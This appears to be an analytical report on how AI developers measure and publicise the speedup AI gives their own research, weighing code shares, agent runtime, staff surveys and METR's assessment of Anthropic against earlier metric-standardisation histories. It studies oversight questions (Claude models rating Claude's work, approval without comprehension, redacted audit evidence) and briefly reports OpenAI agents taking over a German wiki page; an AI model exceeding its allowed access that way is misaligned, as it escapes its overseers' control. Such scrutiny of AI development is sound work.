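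FASB asked again in *Financial Key Performance Indicators for Business Entities* (2024), with comments due by April 30, 2025. Deloitte's *FASB Requests Feedback on Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2024) lists the main questions as whether to standardise any of these indicators and whether to require or allow them in the financial statements. FASB's examples include free cash flow, adjusted net income and EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) (Ohio Society of CPAs, 2024). FASB considered only measures derived from financial statements or accounting records, so user counts are outside this project too.

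The replies were divided. Most members of a committee at the accountants' association IMA (2025) supported a project, though some thought other work was more urgent. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, advised FASB in a letter not to take it up (Quaadman, 2025, *U S Chamber Comments KPI FASB Final*). FASB does not appear to have announced a decision since.

### What the routes needed

The time each route took depends on where one starts counting:

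| Measure | Starting point | Common rules | Time taken | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds from operations | Nareit's first definition, 1991 | Main clarifications complete, 2002 | 11 years | SEC staff and investors |
| Newspaper circulation | Advertisers' meeting, 1898 | Audit bureau, 1914 | 16 years (67 from the 1847 challenge) | The bureau's auditors |
| IFRS 18 measures | IASB's draft, 2019 | In force, 2027 | About 7 years | Company auditors |
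| US financial KPIs | FASB's consultation, 2021 | None | 5 years so far | Undecided |

In each successful case, people could agree on what they were counting. Depreciation was already in a REIT's accounts, and a paid newspaper copy was a physical object with a price. Daily users are harder to agree on because platforms offer different services, and using one may be very different from using another.

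Some readers also wanted to compare companies and could act on the result. An advertiser choosing between two newspapers lost money if one exaggerated its circulation, and could take its business to the other. The figures could be checked against records that the company couldn't easily rewrite, such as newsprint invoices or audited accounts. An AI developer's figure for the share of its code written by AI has no obvious equivalent to the newsprint invoice.

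These conditions aren't sufficient. The same companies report adjusted FFO and Nareit FFO to the same investors, using the same accounting records, but adjusted FFO has no common definition because its users disagree about what it should measure. Incentives probably matter as well. Nareit's formula adds back a large cost for almost every REIT, so its members could accept a common definition and still report a better figure than under GAAP. A standard that made most of them look worse would have been much harder for a trade body to adopt. The IASB can impose rules without companies' consent, but so far it has required companies to explain their adjusted profits and let them choose the definitions.

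## Which speedup figures do AI developers publish, and have their definitions moved?

AI developers decide for themselves what to count, as property companies did before 1991. The main speedup figures come from four documents published between April and September 2026. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), a post for its cloud computing conference, gave the share of code written by AI. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave several kinds of figure. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's research and development its Claude models lead.

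| Developer | Figure | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 50% the previous autumn |
| Anthropic | More than 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 |
| Anthropic | 8 times | Code merged per engineer | 2024, or 2021–2025 |
| Anthropic | 4 times | Output, as staff estimate it | The same kinds of projects without AI |
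| Anthropic | 52 times | Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrites it | The starting code |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays | Hours that agents run | Each workday of human labour |
| OpenAI | More than $600 a day | AI use by the median researcher, at API prices | Modest use in January |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February |

Merging code means adding it to the shared codebase. API prices are what outside customers pay to use the same models.

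### More than 80 percent, or more than 90?

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90 percent or more. According to a footnote, their estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and because other software, not people, wrote some of the lines not credited to Claude.

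As shown earlier, leaving out machine-generated lines raises the code share, and the other choices can raise it further. Suppose a developer merges 1,000 lines, and its records attribute 780 to AI, 120 to engineers and 100 to ordinary software tools, but AI wrote 30 of the 120 lines attributed to engineers. The staff also have another 500 lines of experimental scripts that they never merged, and AI wrote 480 of those.

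| Definition | AI lines | All lines | Code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 780 | 1,000 | 78% |
| Without machine-generated lines | 780 | 900 | 87% |
| With the missed AI lines credited to AI | 810 | 900 | 90% |
| With unmerged scripts included | 1,290 | 1,400 | 92% |

The first step makes the most difference here, and neither denominator is clearly right. Leaving out the machine-generated lines suits someone who wants to know how much typing engineers still do. Someone worried about code that no person wrote would add those lines to the AI's, which gives 88 percent of merged code.

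Anthropic deserves credit for the footnote. Unlike Netflix with its two-minute rule, Anthropic moved to a narrower definition that lowered its number, and it published the old number beside the new one and said why they differ. It did not say how much of the gap each reason explains, so readers can't convert one figure into the other. It also did not explain in the essay who gets credit for a line that Claude drafts and an engineer corrects, and that choice could make the share too high.

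Despite the footnote, the two figures circulated as if they were the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and a Decoder article with a headline share of over 90 percent both reported on the same essay.

### Eight times as much code as when?

Anthropic gives two baselines for its output figure. It writes in the essay's introduction that its engineers on average ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Later in the essay, it writes that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

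The difference matters because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to rise. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day from 2021 to 2024, 200 in 2025, and 800 now. The current figure is 8 times the 2024 level but only 6.7 times the five-year average of 120. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, takes the baseline to be 2021 to 2024, which gives the same multiple as 2024 alone. Anthropic probably meant that baseline, in which case the introduction somewhat overstates the increase. The two sentences also switch between an average engineer and a typical one, and a few very prolific engineers can raise the average without changing what is typical.

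Anthropic calls the 8-times figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure would be nearly worthless if Anthropic rewarded staff for writing more lines of code, but the company says it doesn't.

A reader can also check the output figure against the code share. In 2024, when Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code, the engineer merged 100 lines a day. At 800 lines a day, with Claude writing 80 percent, the other 160 lines are still 60 percent more than the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers who can hand the typing to Claude probably don't type more than they used to, so many of the 160 lines are likely to be machine-generated code or Claude's work that the attribution system missed. If Claude's true share were 90 percent, only 80 lines would be left, which is easier to believe. The check is rough, because the two figures cover slightly different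 periods and the 2024 code also included machine-generated lines, but it supports Anthropic's description of "more than 80 percent" as conservative.

### What did Anthropic ask its staff?

Anthropic has published at least two sets of staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and it published the results that December (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude in 60 percent of their work and estimated a 50 percent productivity gain, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as they would have without it.

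The 2025 result, a gain of 50 percent or an uplift of 1.5, and the uplift of 4 reported seven months later don't form a series, because the two surveys put different questions to different groups. The 2026 poll asked about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models at all. It counted only the kinds of projects that people would have been working on anyway, and it drew on research teams, whereas the 2025 survey covered engineers as well as researchers. Better models probably account for much of the increase, but outsiders can't separate their effect from the effect of these changes in the survey.

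The condition about projects excludes work such as the 800-plus fixes Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years of labour saved would give that engineer an enormous uplift, although Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened without AI.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The warning is fair but vague, since "somewhat lower" could mean 3.5 or 2.

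### How much does the starting code matter?

The largest number in the essay comes from a test that Anthropic runs at every model release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

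The result depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. Suppose the original program takes 52 minutes and Claude gets it down to one. If a researcher had first spent a day reducing it to 13 minutes, the same final program would count as a 13-fold speedup instead of a 52-fold one. Anthropic points out this problem, warns against treating the result as a real-world training speedup, and recommends comparing models with each other instead. That comparison is sound because the task stays the same from one release to the next. The test therefore has a better baseline than any other figure in the essay has, but it measures one well-defined task and not the speed of Anthropic's research.

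### What is an agent-workday?

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day, including subagents (agents started by other agents).

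Suppose a researcher starts one agent, which starts three subagents, and all four run for two hours. Together they have run for eight hours, or one agent-workday. They may not have done a day's worth of research, because an agent adds as much runtime when its approach fails as when it succeeds. A better model could even lower the number of agent-workdays, if it finished the same tasks in half the time and researchers gave it no extra work.

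The spending figure has similar weaknesses. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, measured at customer prices rather than OpenAI's own costs. If OpenAI halved its prices, the figure would halve even if nobody worked differently. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, so a fairly small group of heavy users may account for much of the 3.1 agent-workdays. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, to include people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and says its data cover most but not all agent use.

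OpenAI also counts experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Because this average leaves out people who run no experiments, it can rise while the total falls. If five people run 15 experiments each and five others run 5 each, the average is 10. If the second group then stops running experiments, the average rises to 15, but the total falls from 100 to 75. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but publishing the total alongside the average would rule it out. OpenAI itself cautions that its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so researchers could have run more experiments without any help from agents.

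OpenAI is open about the limits of these measures and, in line with Amdahl's law, expects overall progress to grow more slowly than they do. It also reported that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a very small part of what agents produced.

OpenAI's most persuasive evidence may be a chart of how often its researchers ask other teams for technical help. Posts to one of the main support channels have fallen, and OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Researchers have no reason to ask fewer questions just to improve a statistic. The decline suggests that agents now solve many of these problems, but it doesn't show how much faster research goes as a result.

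OpenAI also announced that, according to its own measurements, it had met its target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A task can count even if a human has to intervene. OpenAI set the target, defined the term and decided that it had succeeded, like a company that meets a profit forecast using its own definition of profit.

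OpenAI later used the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business, as an example of how more capable models let customers take on more work. OpenAI repeated that people still set the research priorities, but readers of a sales argument are likely to take 3.1 agent-workdays as three extra days of work.

### What does it mean for Claude to lead?

Anthropic's September figure rates research and development tasks instead of counting code. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and approves. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work. More than 90 percent was rated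 at least "collaborates", the next level down, and none was fully autonomous.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes Anthropic's method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

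This is closer to what people want to know than a count of lines, because it also covers work such as planning and analysis. But a scale with a few broad levels can make small changes look large. If engineers used to agree a plan with Claude before it started a routine task, and now give it the goal and check the result, the task moves from "collaborates" to "leads", even though Claude may be only slightly more capable. If many tasks were just below "leads" in February, a modest improvement could explain much of the jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent. The result also depends on how tasks are weighted, since a task done every hour matters more than one done twice a year.

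It isn't clear that a Claude model can rate Claude's work fairly. Anthropic tested for this kind of bias in June, on a different measure. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so it doesn't simply favour Claude models. The second result also shows how much the 64 percent figure depends on the choice of researchers' weaker moments, which Anthropic acknowledges.

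Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개*, a Korean summary of the report, that outside verification of the 26 percent figure would require, among other things, a check of the judge by an outside party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR has already made one such visit, but it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

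Bodkin and colleagues raise the further limitation that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Two laboratories could both report 26 percent even if engineers at one study everything Claude produces and engineers at the other approve it after a glance.

### Did Google's definition stay the same?

Google has published the share of its new code that AI generates more often than the other two companies have. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the share was more than a quarter (Fortune, 2024). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it was around 30 percent in April 2025. Google's April 2026 post put it at 75 percent, up from 50 percent the previous autumn.

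The wording has stayed much the same, since both the 2024 and 2026 statements describe the share of new code that AI generated. Readers can't tell whether the definition has also stayed the same, because the April 2026 post doesn't include one. Google doesn't say whether it counts lines, characters or whole changes, whether the denominator includes machine-generated code, or how it counts an AI draft that an engineer half rewrites before approving. With the rules from the example above, a company's figure could rise from 78 to 87 percent between two announcements without any change in how the company describes it.

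Even if the definition stays the same, the figure now describes a different kind of work. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that engineers used to give AI prompts to complete and now supervise groups of autonomous agents. Code from both ways of working counts as AI-generated and approved by an engineer, but an engineer who accepts one suggested line has usually just thought about what it should do, while one who approves a thousand lines from an agent may not have thought about each line.

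In the April post, Google also claims that agents and engineers together finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Google chose the example, and the baseline is hypothetical, because its engineers were already using AI a year earlier. Semafor called such claims "pretty impossible to fact-check".

People who compare companies often miss these differences. Semafor wrote that Meta was aiming for similar levels to Google's 75 percent by the middle of the year, but Meta's target was for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of their code. If all engineers wrote equal amounts and the rest used no AI, Meta could meet that target with AI writing only 49 percent of its code. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. That is true, but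 it combines Anthropic's attributed lines and Google's undefined share with an 80 percent figure that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave in an interview.

### Do new measures appear because the old ones are full?

A code share can't exceed 100 percent, and it becomes less informative as it approaches that limit. When it rises from 80 to 90 percent, the share left to people and other software halves, but the published figure grows by only an eighth. So a developer that wants to inform the public needs a new measure at about the same time as one that just wants another rising number to announce.

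Anthropic's choice in September fits the first motive fairly well. If it had wanted to look as automated as possible, it could have led with the 90 percent of work in which Claude at least collaborates. The three subjects it chose to measure (AI-led research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power) also leave out code per engineer, which a company that wanted to flatter itself would have kept. That measure has no upper limit that would have forced Anthropic to replace it, so Anthropic more likely dropped it because it had already called it an overstatement.

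But the 26 percent figure has also grown fastest, from almost nothing in six months. When Twitter switched from monthly to daily users, it also adopted a smaller figure that was growing. Twitter's monthly count was falling, however, and there is no sign that Anthropic's code share was.

A sharply rising figure also suited Anthropic's argument because it makes a slowdown of AI development seem more urgent, whether or not it makes the company look good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown days before the company presented the new measures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company presented them as a way to support one.

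There is more reason to suspect OpenAI of choosing a flattering measure. Agent runtime has no upper limit, and it rises whenever researchers leave more agents running. OpenAI says that such data are easy to collect, while measures closer to progress, such as how often agents succeed, are harder to develop and validate. That is plausible, and OpenAI also published success rates. It may also have wanted to appear open, since Fortune (2026) reports that it released the figures just after news that it had failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

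So far, the only clear change of definition is Anthropic's move from 90 percent to 80 percent, which made its figure less impressive. Most of these measures have been published only once, so there have been few chances to see another change. Google has published the longest series but has explained the least about what it counts. Anthropic explained its code share much better than Google did, but later became less precise. In its August 2026 risk report, it said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which could be a larger or smaller share than in May.

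## How far do the published figures differ from the measured speedup?

Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2024, and its research staff estimated in March 2026 that they produced 4 times as much with AI as without it. After eleven weeks of work inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so the differences between them don't by themselves show that Anthropic exaggerated. A large increase in code can go with a much smaller increase in research.

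In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, coding took 40 percent of the time and became 5 times faster, which made the whole job about 1.5 times faster. Each result still needed the same amount of code, so code output also rose only about 1.5 times, and it couldn't have risen more than about 1.7 times however fast coding became. So unless the rest of their job has also sped up a lot, Anthropic's engineers now write about 5 times as much code for each result, and the speedup depends on what the additional code is worth.

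### Does 8 times the code mean twice the research?

In July 2026 Kwa argued that 8 times the code implies an uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers, even if AI helps them with nothing except coding. The argument starts from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Under this formula, each additional line of code is worth less than the one before. If β is one half and other work stays the same, doubling the code raises research output by 41 percent, and producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^β, or 2.8.

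Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding because that was roughly the middle of the answers people gave. The uplift is 2.3 if the share was 40 percent and 1.7 if it was a quarter. It is above 2 only if the share was more than a third.

The formula also assumes that researchers can replace other work with code to a moderate degree, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run. Kwa tested other assumptions, and they made surprisingly little difference:

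| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Implied increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poorly) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (moderately) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (well) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 (very well) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would produce 8 times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free many hours for that other work. If code is a good replacement, they would spend nearly all their time on it, so a modest increase in coding speed would be enough. The two effects almost cancel out when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to 8. When Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

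Apart from allowing for diminishing value, all of these estimates treat a new line of code as equal to an old one. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Using a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase from 8 times to 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

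Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, so its wordiness had already raised the first figure. This is a good argument as long as AI's code stayed equally wordy, but Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

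Some new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Anthropic's count includes anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, whatever their job. Product code can earn money without improving the next model. Finally, the formula assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but some may write more code because it has become more fun.

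Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, partly because they take these problems more seriously, and moderate corrections are enough to bring the estimate below 2. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, 8 times the code is only 2.7 times the useful code, and the uplift is 1.6. Kwa's argument therefore shows that an uplift above 2 is plausible but does not establish it. It does show convincingly that nobody should expect 8 times the code to produce close to 8 times the research.

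### From a faster researcher to a faster laboratory

When a laboratory's researchers become faster, its research speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research equals labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times faster, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

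Anthropic had said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa did not see this as a contradiction, because a laboratory can have an uplift above 2 and still progress less than twice as fast.

The conversion is even less favourable if AI speeds up only part of the labour. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers work 1.6 times faster but that AI progress overall is only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. Larger training runs and more data provide the rest.

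### What happened when METR timed developers

Anthropic's figure of 4 comes from its staff's own estimates. METR has some of the best evidence on how much people misjudge their own uplift. In a trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

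The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved enormously since then. The misjudgement is still relevant because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether the tools sped up or slowed down work they have just finished. But these developers had little experience with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, so the error of about 40 percentage points can't simply be subtracted from Anthropic's figure.

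In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals ran from a clear saving to a 9 percent slowdown. In February 2026 METR said its data were only very weak evidence of how much AI was now helping.

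The trial failed because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 9 hours each and the other four to 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38 percent. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10 percent.

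METR thinks its estimates are therefore probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

The breakdown makes it harder for outsiders to check developers' figures. A trial needs people who will work without AI, and fewer will agree to do so as AI becomes more useful. The heaviest users, who most resemble the staff of an AI laboratory, are the most likely to refuse. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI.

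### Three times the speed, but how much more value?

METR also tried to get better answers from surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had affected their work. METR reports a median answer of 3x for how much faster they worked, and medians between 1.4x and 2x for three versions of a question about how much more valuable their work had become.

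Both answers can be right for the same person. Suppose a researcher spends 90 hours working with AI and finishes an analysis that would have taken 120 hours by hand and an interactive dashboard that would have taken 200. The dashboard is only worth as much as 10 hours of ordinary work. The researcher has done 320 hours' worth of tasks in 90 hours, a speed uplift of 3.6, but the value uplift is 120 plus 10, divided by 90, or 1.4.

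METR suspects that staff in Anthropic's surveys have counted tasks they would never have done without AI. This seems a fairer criticism of the earlier surveys than of the March 2026 poll, whose instructions were to consider only the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. Even then, someone can do more work on the same project than it needs.

The METR survey's sample may include too many enthusiasts, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied and the other respondents came largely from METR's staff and their contacts. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had given a value uplift of 10 or more on at least two questions. They could find public work from only two, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

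Respondents also estimated that their value uplift was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 a year later. The increase is believable, but it doesn't show that either number is correct, because the same people supplied both from memory.

A company could also compare activity with results, without asking anyone to judge their own productivity. Suppose a company adopts AI and then has 2.8 times as much coding activity but only 1.3 times as many software releases. With a coding share of one half, Kwa's formula would give 1.7 times as much output. The actual increase of 1.3 times corresponds to a coding share of about a quarter, and with that share, 8 times the code would give an uplift of only 1.7. If an AI developer's own records showed a similar pattern, Kwa's estimate would be too high.

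### A missing answer counted as a no

Staff surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic ran the survey.

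The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent, although a 45 percent chance would be alarming. Employees read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

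Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, but not the participants who had answered "unlikely", and reported that the five had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one.

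METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on the five respondents. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. But with only 16 respondents, each answer is 6 percent of the sample, and a company that follows up only on unwelcome answers will tend to end up with fewer of them. A manager who searches for one-off costs but ignores one-off gains biases the profit figure in the same way.

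### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026, is the most direct outside evidence on the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, required about 2.5 full-time staff, and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not have access to the unreleased models themselves and had not asked for it.

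Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The researchers measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph, puts the later trend at 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would have been about 15 points a year.

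The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The researchers also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. Benchmark scores are also nearing their maximum, as code shares do, which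 makes it harder to tell the newest models apart.

| METR's estimate | Pace of progress compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

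Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which is also based on evidence that METR could not publish. The public data alone would support the more cautious conclusion that progress has probably accelerated, but possibly by only a small amount.

dprkay suggests that much of the acceleration could be a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. A jump by itself fits the data poorly, but a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a jump and nothing else. The unreleased models that METR plotted continue the steeper trend, which makes that hard to believe.

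### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The researchers were confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, but they thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. According to Brinsa, one researcher said AI had led people to try experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

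The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments, that Anthropic's acceleration may instead come from the same improvement in training that sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures at about that time. Nobody credited coding agents with that doubling, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

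This explanation fits the timing well and would make the earlier period an unusually slow baseline. If it is right, AI's share could be far below 80 percent, and progress should not accelerate again, because the improvement in training happened only once. But METR saw internal evidence about the causes, which nostalgebraist did not, and still gave AI most of the credit for the pace in October 2026.

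Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that some of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example through new training methods. The less of the speedup someone attributes to AI labour, the more they have to attribute to easier progress. Davidson still thinks AI has added enough labour to rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back.

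Readers can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on the share due to AI, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing.

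Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, because a table of which methods had improved most would be valuable to a competitor. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

An auditor's working papers are confidential too, but auditors apply standards they did not write, and a company can't drop part of the audit at will. METR had to devise its own method. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

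### How much of the gap is inflation?

The three headline numbers now look like this:

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer | April to June 2026 | 2021–2024 | Anthropic's records |
| 4 times | Output per person | March 2026 | The same work without AI | Median of 130 staff estimates |
| About 2 times | Rate at which benchmark scores rise | October 2025 to October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |

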